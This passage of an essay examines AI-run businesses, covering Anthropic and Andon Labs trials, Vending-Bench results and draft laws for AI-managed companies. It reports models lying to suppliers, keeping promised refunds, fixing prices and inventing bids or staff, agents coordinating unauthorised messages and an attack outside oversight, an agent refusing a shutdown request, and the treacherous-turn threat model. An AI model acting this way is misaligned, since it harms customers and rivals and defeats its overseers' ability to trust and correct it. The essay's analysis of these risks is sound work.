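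The most effective guardrail, a sentence in the request forbidding false tax returns, thus depends on the person making the request, and someone who wants a false return is unlikely to add it. An employer could attach the ban automatically to every request from its staff, but this wouldn't help if the employer wanted the false return.

The experiments may overstate how independent people are at work. The human agents had no career at stake and no long relationship with the person instructing them, and PsyPost notes that the studies could not capture such relationships or the possibility of collusion. An employee who needs the salary might comply much more often than 42 per cent of the time. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) all came out in 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be very different for models on sale in 2026.

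Developers could in principle train a model to refuse more reliably than any workforce, because it doesn't fear dismissal and every copy would have the same training. But whether the model refused would then depend on the developer. A company that disliked a model's refusals could also look for a more compliant one, much as the decision-makers in Hamman and colleagues' experiments could hire another agent.

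### Three cases of collective action

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. They asked Google to leave the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned. Fewer than one in twenty employees signed, but AI specialists were scarce and could easily find other jobs, and the contract was worth very little compared with Google's revenue. That June the company told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

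Google's staff restrained the company, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In this respect the programme resembled tasks that need only one willing person. The change at Google did not last, as the company removed the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025.

Google was much less accommodating when more money was at stake. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-in protests against Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion for Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract. The two protests also differed in their methods and in how many colleagues joined them, so the size of the contract may not fully explain Google's different response.

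The most effective threat to stop work came from the staff of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had offered to hire them. Within five days of the firing, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

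Unlike the participants in Bonn, OpenAI's employees could see from the letter how many colleagues had signed, and Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by leaving. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

The board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman. It ran the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to see that advanced AI benefited humanity, even at investors' expense. In their letter, the staff complained that the directors had said that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". By threatening to leave, the employees defended the company's commercial course against the board that was supposed to be able to interrupt it. It is less clear that the board wanted to change that course. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a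 law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that it had not arisen from concerns about safety or the pace of development.

This is the clearest example here of a company resisting those formally in charge of it, but nearly everyone who worked there shared the aim that prevailed. A workforce's power to refuse protects outsiders only if the staff care about them. The East India companies' employees also disobeyed orders, often to enrich themselves.

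In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The staff of one company can't easily influence the pace of AI development, because if they slow down, a competitor can carry on, as the Pentagon's other contractors did with Maven. A letter signed by people at several companies can address this problem better than a petition to one employer. But people can sign a letter without refusing to work, so their leverage depends on whether managers believe they would leave, and on how much of the work AI agents could do without them. If the companies did slow down, it would be hard to separate the letter's influence from that of regulators, accidents or executives who already agreed with it.

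### Refusals and compliance that leave no record

These cases are well known partly because so many people took part and, in two of them, the company gave way. Such a sample can make refusal look more effective than it is. Suppose employees object to company plans 200 times and succeed 20 times. If journalists report 16 of the successes but only 9 of the 180 failures, a reader who sees only these 25 cases will conclude that refusal works 64 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

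Even the 200 don't include the many employees who never object. Someone who dislikes an order but carries it out usually has no reason to write that down, and a colleague who quietly finds another job may say it was for the new salary. At DuPont, the note about what the lawyers and doctors would probably want became public only because people later sued.

Successful refusals can be just as hard to see. A manager may drop an idea because the engineers would never agree to it, or may not think of it at all for the same reason, and in either case nobody writes a petition. We therefore can't judge from news reports how much refusal restrains companies overall. If AI agents replaced those engineers, the manager would no longer have to consider what the engineers might refuse to do, and an observer might see no change until someone proposed a plan the engineers would have stopped.

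## Trials of businesses run by AI agents

Engineers can restrain a company by refusing to do something only while the company needs engineers. Since 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, have put agents in charge of small businesses to find out how much of the work still needs a person. They began with a fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and in 2026 Andon Labs opened a boutique and a café. These trials are the most direct evidence on whether a business run by AI can operate without people. They also distinguish the need for human decisions from the need for human labour, since a shop can do without a human manager and still need somebody to stack the shelves.

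### A fridge in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's office. Claudius's written instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees stocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

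The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. After an employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For part of one morning, it also claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand.

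By late August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of more than $14,000, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though people regularly stepped in. One agent held a "happy hour", selling $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he was buying, leaving him with $49,000 in free credit. The agent also agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After somebody asked whether the business could afford this, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

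These failures come closer to divergence than most of what ordinary companies have done. At Banda and DuPont, people with authority wanted what the company did, but nobody in charge of the vending machines wanted to sell a car for a dollar. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too ready to agree to customers' requests. If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, Claudius's goal was closer to pleasing the person writing to it than to making money. However, it did not strongly resist correction. Andon Labs found that when its staff or a well-meaning customer reminded an agent about profit, this usually helped the agent return to that goal.

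### Adding a boss and a colleague

The shop did better in its second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a web browser, a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, because Anthropic wanted a person to check each purchase. It kept the goal of making a profit through two changes of model only because people gave that goal to each new model.

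Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests for leniency towards customers and granted about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite Cash's management.

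Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it was a poor check on Claudius's mistakes. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job. One of the most helpful changes was a rule that Claudius must research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic compared this to rediscovering bureaucracy. Organisation can therefore improve on a single agent, but in this shop the gain came from procedures and specialisation that people had designed.

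People also had to supply legal knowledge. Cash was ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius offered a customer a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic's team had to take control back.

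Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

### A boutique and a café

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026 and sells books, candles, games and snacks. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. The rent totals $270,000, more than Luna's budget could cover.

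Luna, which runs on Claude, picked the stock, designed the logo, and interviewed and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that the founders helped with permits, and that Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find somebody at the last minute.

It is unclear how many of the decisions are Luna's. Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Petersson has claimed Andon Labs' businesses have no human decision-makers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, states that nobody had approved the agent's latest orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, but that it took broken tools and strategic questions to a human "Board". An SFGate reporter who visited in September, quoted in Slashdot's *A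 Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that Luna still needed people to rubber-stamp its decisions.

Luna's account deserves the least weight. In the same post, Luna claimed to own the shop's outcomes, but it told Sherwood News that Andon Labs owned them. Another Andon Labs agent had invented four named employees when someone from the company asked who set its prices.

In August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who kept arriving late, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna had let this go on for months because its memory no longer held the staff handbook it had written. Luna acted after people at Andon Labs, outside the shop, reminded it that the handbook existed, so the policy persisted only because they remembered it. Barmann thought they had more or less led Luna to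 the decision.

The remaining staff correct Luna in smaller ways. One clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back, because it would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but described himself as almost running the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

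At the end of April, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) said the boutique was reportedly profitable. By mid-September its $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and the SFGate reporter noted that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. If the balance fell by $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last until about the spring of 2027, about two years before the lease ends.

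The Stockholm café opened on 18 April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. It had a budget of about $21,000 and instructions to be profitable and friendly. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and secured a permit for outdoor seating, and the café later passed a Swedish labour inspection. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, though some of the spending was on setup. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had no bread for sandwiches. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff explained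 that the eggs would probably explode in it.

Mona is active only about once every half hour, so the baristas run the café without a manager for most of the day. Alchian argued that companies that keep losing money disappear, but the two businesses can stay open without supporting themselves because Andon Labs covers their losses in order to learn from them.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests models in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a year. The agent negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. A model's score is its average final bank balance over five runs.

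In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017, ahead of $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The highest score reported by the end of July was Claude Opus 5's $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. Opus 5 made about 18 per cent of that estimate, though no person has earned $63,000 in the simulation.

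Andon Labs has instructed models in this test to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance. Like the profit control in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, this instruction leaves the methods to the agent. Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". In Arena, a version where several agents compete and can email one another, the model agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water.

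The instruction does not fully explain this behaviour, because later models differed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and found no deception or attempts to gain power over rivals. The model also earned much less than the Opus and Sonnet models before it. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to the old conduct, lying to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planning to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* notes that in other simulations Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

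TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 still finished second in the Arena round of 24 July with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, so good results on one set of tests may not carry over to a test scored only on profit.

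A simulation can make a model look worse than it would be in a real business, because no real customer loses a refund and the model may treat the simulation as a game. In the office trials, customers tried to trick the agents several times a day, which few real shopkeepers face, so an agent with ordinary customers might have lost less money.

### Groups made up only of AI agents

A human conspiracy has to recruit people who might refuse or tell others. In Arena, the agents knew that their rivals were also AI systems, and some agreed on prices without any person suggesting it. Andon Labs saw very little conflict inside a single business, where two agents worked under a chief executive agent for months and neither tried to overrule or bypass it. This makes an AI workforce easier to direct than the East India companies' servants were, but it also leaves no colleague to object to a bad order.

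A much larger group of agents acted together in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that many agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged unauthorised messages, and that hundreds of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until the attack was over. A group with no human members can evidently coordinate on something its owner did not ask for, and the power to switch it off is of little use until the owner notices what it is doing. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, so their aim may have come from the test. One incident cannot show how often such groups would form in a business, where the work and the rewards are different.

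### What people still supplied

| Trial | Who chose the goal | Who supplied money and legal standing | Who did the physical work | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office vending machines, 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | The companies running the trials | Andon Labs staff and people in each office | The companies running the trials |
| Vending-Bench 2, results to July 2026 | Andon Labs | Nobody: the money and contracts were imaginary | Nobody: software simulated it | Andon Labs |
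| Andon Market, from April 2026 | Andon Labs' founders | Andon Labs | Human clerks | Andon Labs |
| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Baristas | Andon Labs |

The simulation comes closest to self-sufficiency, but only because software simulated the landlord, the suppliers and the shelves. Among the real businesses, the vending machines needed the least labour and the café the most. Petersson considers AI ready to run vending machines now, although someone still had to fill them in these trials. He expects AI to be able to run something like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five, but he has an obvious interest in these claims being true.

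Luna depends on people much as an ordinary shop manager does, since a human manager also doesn't choose the owners' goal, sign the lease in person or do all the lifting. The boutique is therefore better evidence that software can do part of a manager's job than that a company can operate without people. Unlike Luna, however, a human manager who lost the staff handbook would probably remember that it had existed.

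None of the trials tested what an agent would do if its owners seriously tried to close a business it was running well. In one test, a Fortune journalist asked an Andon Labs purchasing agent to shut itself down and hand its work to a person. It refused, as it had earlier rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. The journalist had no authority over the agent, and an agent that closed the business whenever a customer told it to would be useless, so the refusal does not show that it would resist its owners. Andon Labs could still have switched it off, and the company reported in August 2025 that it had seen no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown.

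In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets any business owner hand their business over to AI agents with their own access to email, phone and banking. Access to banking removes a check that Anthropic deliberately kept in Project Vend, where a person looked at every purchase.

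## Draft laws for companies without human managers

Andon Labs signed the lease on Luna's boutique because software cannot be a party to a lease. An AI agent can choose the stock and interview the clerks, but a person or a company has to own the goods and owe the wages. In 2026 Argentina's government and officials in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, each proposed a kind of company that AI could run. Some lawyers think American law already allows such a company.

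### An LLC with no members

The possible opening is in the law of limited liability companies, or LLCs. An LLC protects its owners much as a corporation does, but they can write most of its rules themselves in a contract called the operating agreement. Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be human beings, whereas LLC laws generally let the agreement settle who manages. The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a use for this freedom in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). The digital currency Bitcoin already let software hold and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name, and an LLC could let it own other property and make contracts too. His method has four steps:

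1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, which in LLC law means its owner.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The LLC acquires the program.
4. The person withdraws, under a clause that lets the LLC continue without members.

The program would still not be a legal person. But the LLC would be one, and it would act as the program directed.

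The argument depends mainly on its second step. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argued that a contract can give legal effect to any state of an algorithm that people can observe. Courts already enforce contracts to pay whatever amount a gas meter shows, so they would have no obvious reason to refuse to enforce a contract to pay whatever amount a program displays.

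If the method works, the company would have nobody inside it to change or resist its aim, so the aim would persist by default. With no members, it would make little sense to ask whether the aim diverged from what they wanted. The company would also need no human decisions, though it would still have to hire people or other companies for physical work.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. A model statute that many American states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days in a row without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. The lawyer Matthew Scherer concluded that American law would not allow a company with no members, but he accepted that a variation might succeed. In this variation, the founder sets up two LLCs, puts the same program in control of both, makes each the only member of the other, and leaves. Each LLC then has a member,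 so the rule about memberless companies does not apply. Häusermann examined the proposal under Swiss law in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*.

A legislature could require every LLC to have a human member, but Bayern (2019) doubted that this would change much. He compared a company with no members to one with thousands who can act only if they all agree, and so in practice cannot act. He added that American courts usually judge a company's internal arrangements by the law of the state that formed it, so one permissive state would be enough to allow companies without human managers. In his view, only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent them.

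In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) also took the possibility seriously and wanted governments to ban algorithms from running businesses. He thought such companies would be useful mainly for crime and might register wherever the rules were weakest. Both arguments concern what statutes permit, but a judge faced with two empty companies that own each other might well find a reason to look for the person who set them up.

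### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the company law in force since 1972. Most of it concerns ordinary businesses. According to La Nueva's *El Senado debate la ley de Sociedades*, its rules would generally apply only where a company's bylaws did not address a matter, and public registries could not add restrictions of their own. This would give founders some of the freedom that Bayern found in American LLCs.

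The bill also creates two new forms. An automated company operates through algorithms or AI and needs no employees for its ordinary business. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) follows rules written into software and could be wholly or partly autonomous. Its participants hold digital tokens recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

Press accounts differ on whether an automated company would need a human administrator. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister in charge of the bill, defended it before a Senate committee on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) called the new companies "non-human" in its headline and quoted him as seeing no reason to think they would be less safe. The next day, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) described companies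 without humans. But *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina "tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo"* (La Nación, 2026) reported him telling a conference that humans would supervise the companies, which would operate autonomously. He said the government had reached a consensus in Congress on this point.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem. A company with no employees to do its work could still have a human administrator with a legal duty to look after it. Sturzenegger may also have been describing a concession the government had made to win support in Congress. Either way, a minister's report of a consensus does not bind a court, and "supervision" could mean anything from approving each payment to reading an annual summary.

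The answer also affects who pays for harm. Suppose an automated company with $50,000 causes $1 million of damage. If the owners have limited liability and nobody administers the company, the victims can recover at most $50,000. If a human administrator was careless, they may also be able to sue that person. When the committee resumed debate on the bill on 11 August, El Litoral's *El Senado retomó el debate por la reforma integral* described responsibility for automated decisions as unsettled. The committee had also invited the head of the government's financial intelligence unit, because money-laundering investigators need to know who really controls a company. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that the company-law specialist Ricardo Nissen objected that the bill would make business owners responsible for nothing.

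Congress's ordinary session ended on 30 November with no reported committee opinion or Senate vote on the bill. Infobae's *El Gobierno publicó el decreto de la convocatoria a extraordinarias* (2026) reports that Milei called an extra session for December, limited to 11 subjects. Company law is not on the full list in Ámbito's *El Gobierno confirmó el llamado a sesiones extraordinarias* (2026). Unless the government widens the agenda, the Senate cannot return to the bill before the next ordinary session opens in March 2027.

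### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Its manager would have to be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision". People would therefore choose the goals. Each AIC would need a public statement of purpose, which only its owner could amend, and a court could dissolve an AIC that acted outside its purpose.

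The AIC has one owner, called the member, who can be a person or an ordinary Delaware company. The member can replace or retrain the AI agent and can dissolve the AIC at any time. If the agent stops working, the member has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime. Legally, then, nothing would stop the member from changing the AIC's aims, but in practice the member would first have to notice what the agent was doing.

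Neither of Bayern's routes works for an AIC, because an AIC dissolves if it has no member and one AIC cannot be the member of another. An ordinary LLC can be the member, though, and a program might control that LLC. The founders would still have to get a state committee to approve this arrangement and name a human being as the member's representative.

The draft includes rules meant to ensure that an AIC can pay for the harm it does. The AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount that Delaware's Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. If the minimum were $500,000, an AIC with assets of $2 million and debts of $1.6 million would be just over $100,000 short. The member would have to make up the difference, and until then the AIC could not pay the member any profits.

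The outcome is less clear if the same AIC loses a lawsuit for $5 million. One section protects the member from the AIC's debts if the AIC had enough capital when it did the harm. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or by allowing it to do business that the member should have known was outside its purpose. But another section requires the member to add money until the AIC again has enough capital, and lets creditors enforce this requirement. Read literally, the requirement could make the member pay the whole $5 million. The drafters probably did not intend that, since it would leave very little limited liability.

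Under the draft, the AI agent must record every action in a signed log. Courts must presume that the agent knew whatever it could work out from its training, and that it intended the foreseeable results of what it did. Courts often have to decide what a company's managers knew or meant, and this rule lets them do this for an AI agent without deciding whether software has a mind. List's test for agency also avoids the question of consciousness, but the presumption is broader than his test because it would apply even to software that failed it.

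AICs could operate only in a "sandbox", a trial in which regulators suspend some rules for approved businesses and monitor the results. A committee of ten voting members, including the state's attorney general and chief justice, would choose the participants. Each test could last 24 months and the sandbox 30, so a company would have to register within the first six months to get a full-length test. The applicant would have to swear that it can shut the AI agent down.

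The draft's section on membership allows a human member, but only organisations can apply to the sandbox. An AIC may test its business only with "counterparties", a term the draft defines in a way that also excludes individuals. A shop like Luna's, which sells candles and games to passers-by, would apparently not qualify.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) defend the draft in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that a ban would fail and would push AI-run businesses offshore, beyond the reach of any court. In their view, a legal form would give injured parties someone to sue, and the sandbox would let legislators see how such companies behave before making the form permanent. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would chair the committee, so neither is neutral.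 They also write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but the draft lets only the member sue in its name.

The argument about businesses moving offshore has some force, but it also counts against the draft, because founders who dislike its capital rules and activity logs could use an ordinary LLC in another state, if Bayern is right about such LLCs. Delaware's legislature returns in January 2027, and the bill would need three fifths of the votes in each house because it imposes a tax.

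### The company of 1602 as a precedent

In June 2026, Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued over historical precedents for the Argentine bill. Milei defended its non-human corporations by citing the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602. Harari replied in the Financial Times with the example of Batavia, the headquarters the company built after capturing Jayakarta.

According to La Nación, Harari also expected AI corporations to become experts in exploiting legal loopholes and differences between countries' rules. He thought they would be hard to deter from crime if it helped them survive, because prison, the heaviest penalty for human executives and employees, would not affect an AI. Milei answered that legal persons are easier to punish, since a state can fine or dissolve a company.

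The precedent partly supports Milei. A new legal form did help Dutch merchants raise money for voyages that no family firm could have paid for. But the directors of the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, were personally liable for its debts for its first two decades, so it was nearly the opposite of a company whose managers have nothing to lose.

Batavia doesn't quite support Harari's argument, either. Human beings planned and carried out the attack on Jayakarta, and all of them could have gone to prison. But fear of prison restrains managers only when a court is willing to send them there, and these people had no reason to fear it, because the state that might have punished them had given the company the right to keep troops.

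One objection to Harari is that the Dutch East India Company's violence belonged to an imperial age, when European states routinely conquered weaker peoples. This is largely right. The company was meek in Japan, where the government could have expelled it, and the Portuguese Crown conquered Asian ports without a company. An automated company registered in Buenos Aires would have no charter to wage war. But the objection only answers the example of Batavia, not the point about prison, because a company can poison a river or fix the price of bottled water without soldiers.

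Milei's answer has a weakness that did not exist in 1602. When a state dissolves a company run by people, the managers lose their jobs and the staff disperse, but the owner of a dissolved AI-run company may still have a copy of the software and can register another company the next day. Dissolution would hurt that owner mainly through the money lost with the company. Sturzenegger has said that Argentina will regulate AI only if a problem arises, so the penalties that apply in the meantime matter more.

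### When losing money would deter an AI-run company

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think fines can restrain AI if the law can find the right AI to fine. Their paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant in 2030 that offers to speed up its user's slow internet connection. The user accepts, and the assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and recruits many cheap agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and every other system claims to have followed instructions.

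To assign liability for an AI agent's actions, a court would need to trace each action to a responsible human, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They think it would also need "thick" identity, a way of grouping software into lasting agents with consistent goals, because of the principal-agent problem. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, the law can punish the assistant as well as the shop, because the shop often couldn't have known. The owner of an AI agent may be just as ignorant, so Arbel and colleagues want the penalty to fall on the agent.

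One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it, but AI agents would run it, and it would hold the money and computing power the agents use. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if the action carried a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could pass on narrower permissions, such as the right to spend $500 a day on printing.

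Arbel and colleagues argue that fines can deter AI agents. An agent needs resources to achieve any goal, and it cannot run without computing power. A fine takes resources away, so an agent that looks ahead will avoid conduct likely to lead to one, even if it cares nothing for the law. To protect its resources, it will also share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents that respond to penalties.

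An A-corp might therefore have goals of its own more clearly than any human company does. Arbel and colleagues expect its goals to match those of its managing agents, which may differ from what the owners asked for. They treat this gap as a fact about AI that the law has to work with. Their proposal would make it easier to punish a company that diverged from its owners' goals, but wouldn't prevent the divergence.

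Deterrence depends on what a company has to lose. Suppose an AI-run company could make $2 million by breaking a rule, with a one in five chance of being caught and having to pay $20 million.

| Assets before the offence | The most it can lose if caught | Average loss from breaking the rule | Does it pay to break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $20 million | $4 million | No |
| $8 million | $10 million | $2 million | It breaks even |
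| $5 million | $7 million | $1.4 million | Yes |

The poorer company can lose only its $5 million and the $2 million it gained, so a larger fine would make no difference. If the gain is *g* and the chance of being caught is *q*, a company needs more than *g* × (1 − *q*)/*q* in assets before any fine can deter it. If the chance of being caught falls to one in twenty, the $8 million in the table rises to $38 million. A minimum capital rule like Delaware's could help, but a single minimum for every business would be too low for some offences and needlessly high for most companies.

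The threat of prison, by contrast, can deter a human manager however little money the company has. A manager who would get a $20,000 bonus from the same offence, and has a one in five chance of going to prison, should refuse unless they would accept prison for less than $100,000. Managers often escape prison even when investigators catch the company, so the threat is weaker than this example suggests. Still, the difference Harari identified is real, and it matters most for companies with few assets.

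Fines would also fail to deter an agent that doesn't weigh future losses, such as the vending machine agent that agreed to sell a Cybertruck for $1. In simulations, later models focused much more on money, but this led some of them to avoid giving refunds. An agent that cares enough about its balance to fear a fine also has a reason to cheat whenever it expects to get away with it.

An agent with a short task may have no reason to avoid later penalties. If its only goal is to have the highest balance on 31 December, a fine the following March does not affect whether it succeeds. Human managers can be short-sighted too, but most expect to face the later consequences. An agent might also move money out of the A-corp before a court could seize it, or find computing power that the A-corp did not own.

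*How to Count AIs* lists "treacherous turns" among the objections to A-corps. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while others can stop it, then changes course once they can't. The threat of losing resources would work on such an AI for years, and its good record would persuade people to trust it with more. Once the AI had enough power to keep its resources whatever a court ordered, neither that threat nor a fine would deter it, and this is also when a failure of deterrence would do the most damage.

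Under Alchian's theory, selection is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because bankruptcy removes companies that lose money, whether or not they obey the law. If one A-corp pays for clean waste disposal and another dumps its waste without being caught, the second is more likely to survive. The proposal therefore depends on detecting violations, and the signed records would help only if they were accurate and somebody examined them.

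A-corps would work only if they were compulsory, because an owner planning something illegal would not volunteer for one. LoPucki's fear that such companies would register in the least demanding country also applies here. Arbel and colleagues think governments could reduce the problem by controlling access to American markets and to computing power. That is more plausible for a company that sells to American consumers than for one that makes its money from fraud.

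### Whether a company needs people behind it

iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* puts the opposing view, that separate legal personality has always depended on people. A company can have its own property and its owners can have limited liability, but directors and managers have duties of care and loyalty and must answer for how they carry them out. On this view, the law has never accepted a company with nobody responsible behind it. Someone whom an AI wrongly refuses a loan needs a person to claim against, and it is no answer that the AI decided.

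Lawyers have long disagreed about what corporate personality is, and their main theories have different implications for a company without people.

| Theory | What a company is | What follows for a company without people |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | A person only because the law treats it as one | The law can create one if it is useful |
| Aggregate | A name for its members acting together | With no members, there is nothing for the name to refer to |
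| Real entity | An organised group with a will that the law recognises | It depends on whether the company has a will of its own |

Edward Coke's description of a corporation as existing only in the eye of the law belongs to the first theory. Jensen and Meckling's account of the firm as a web of contracts is close to the second, although they also called the company a fiction. The German jurist Otto von Gierke defended the third in the nineteenth century, and French's view of companies as moral persons derives from it. In 1926 the American philosopher John Dewey argued that people had used each theory to support opposite political causes, so lawyers should stop asking what a company really is and look at the consequences of giving it particular rights. This seems the best approach to AI-run companies too. The fiction theory shows that a legislature could create them, which hardly anyone disputes,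 but it doesn't help a legislature decide whether to do so.

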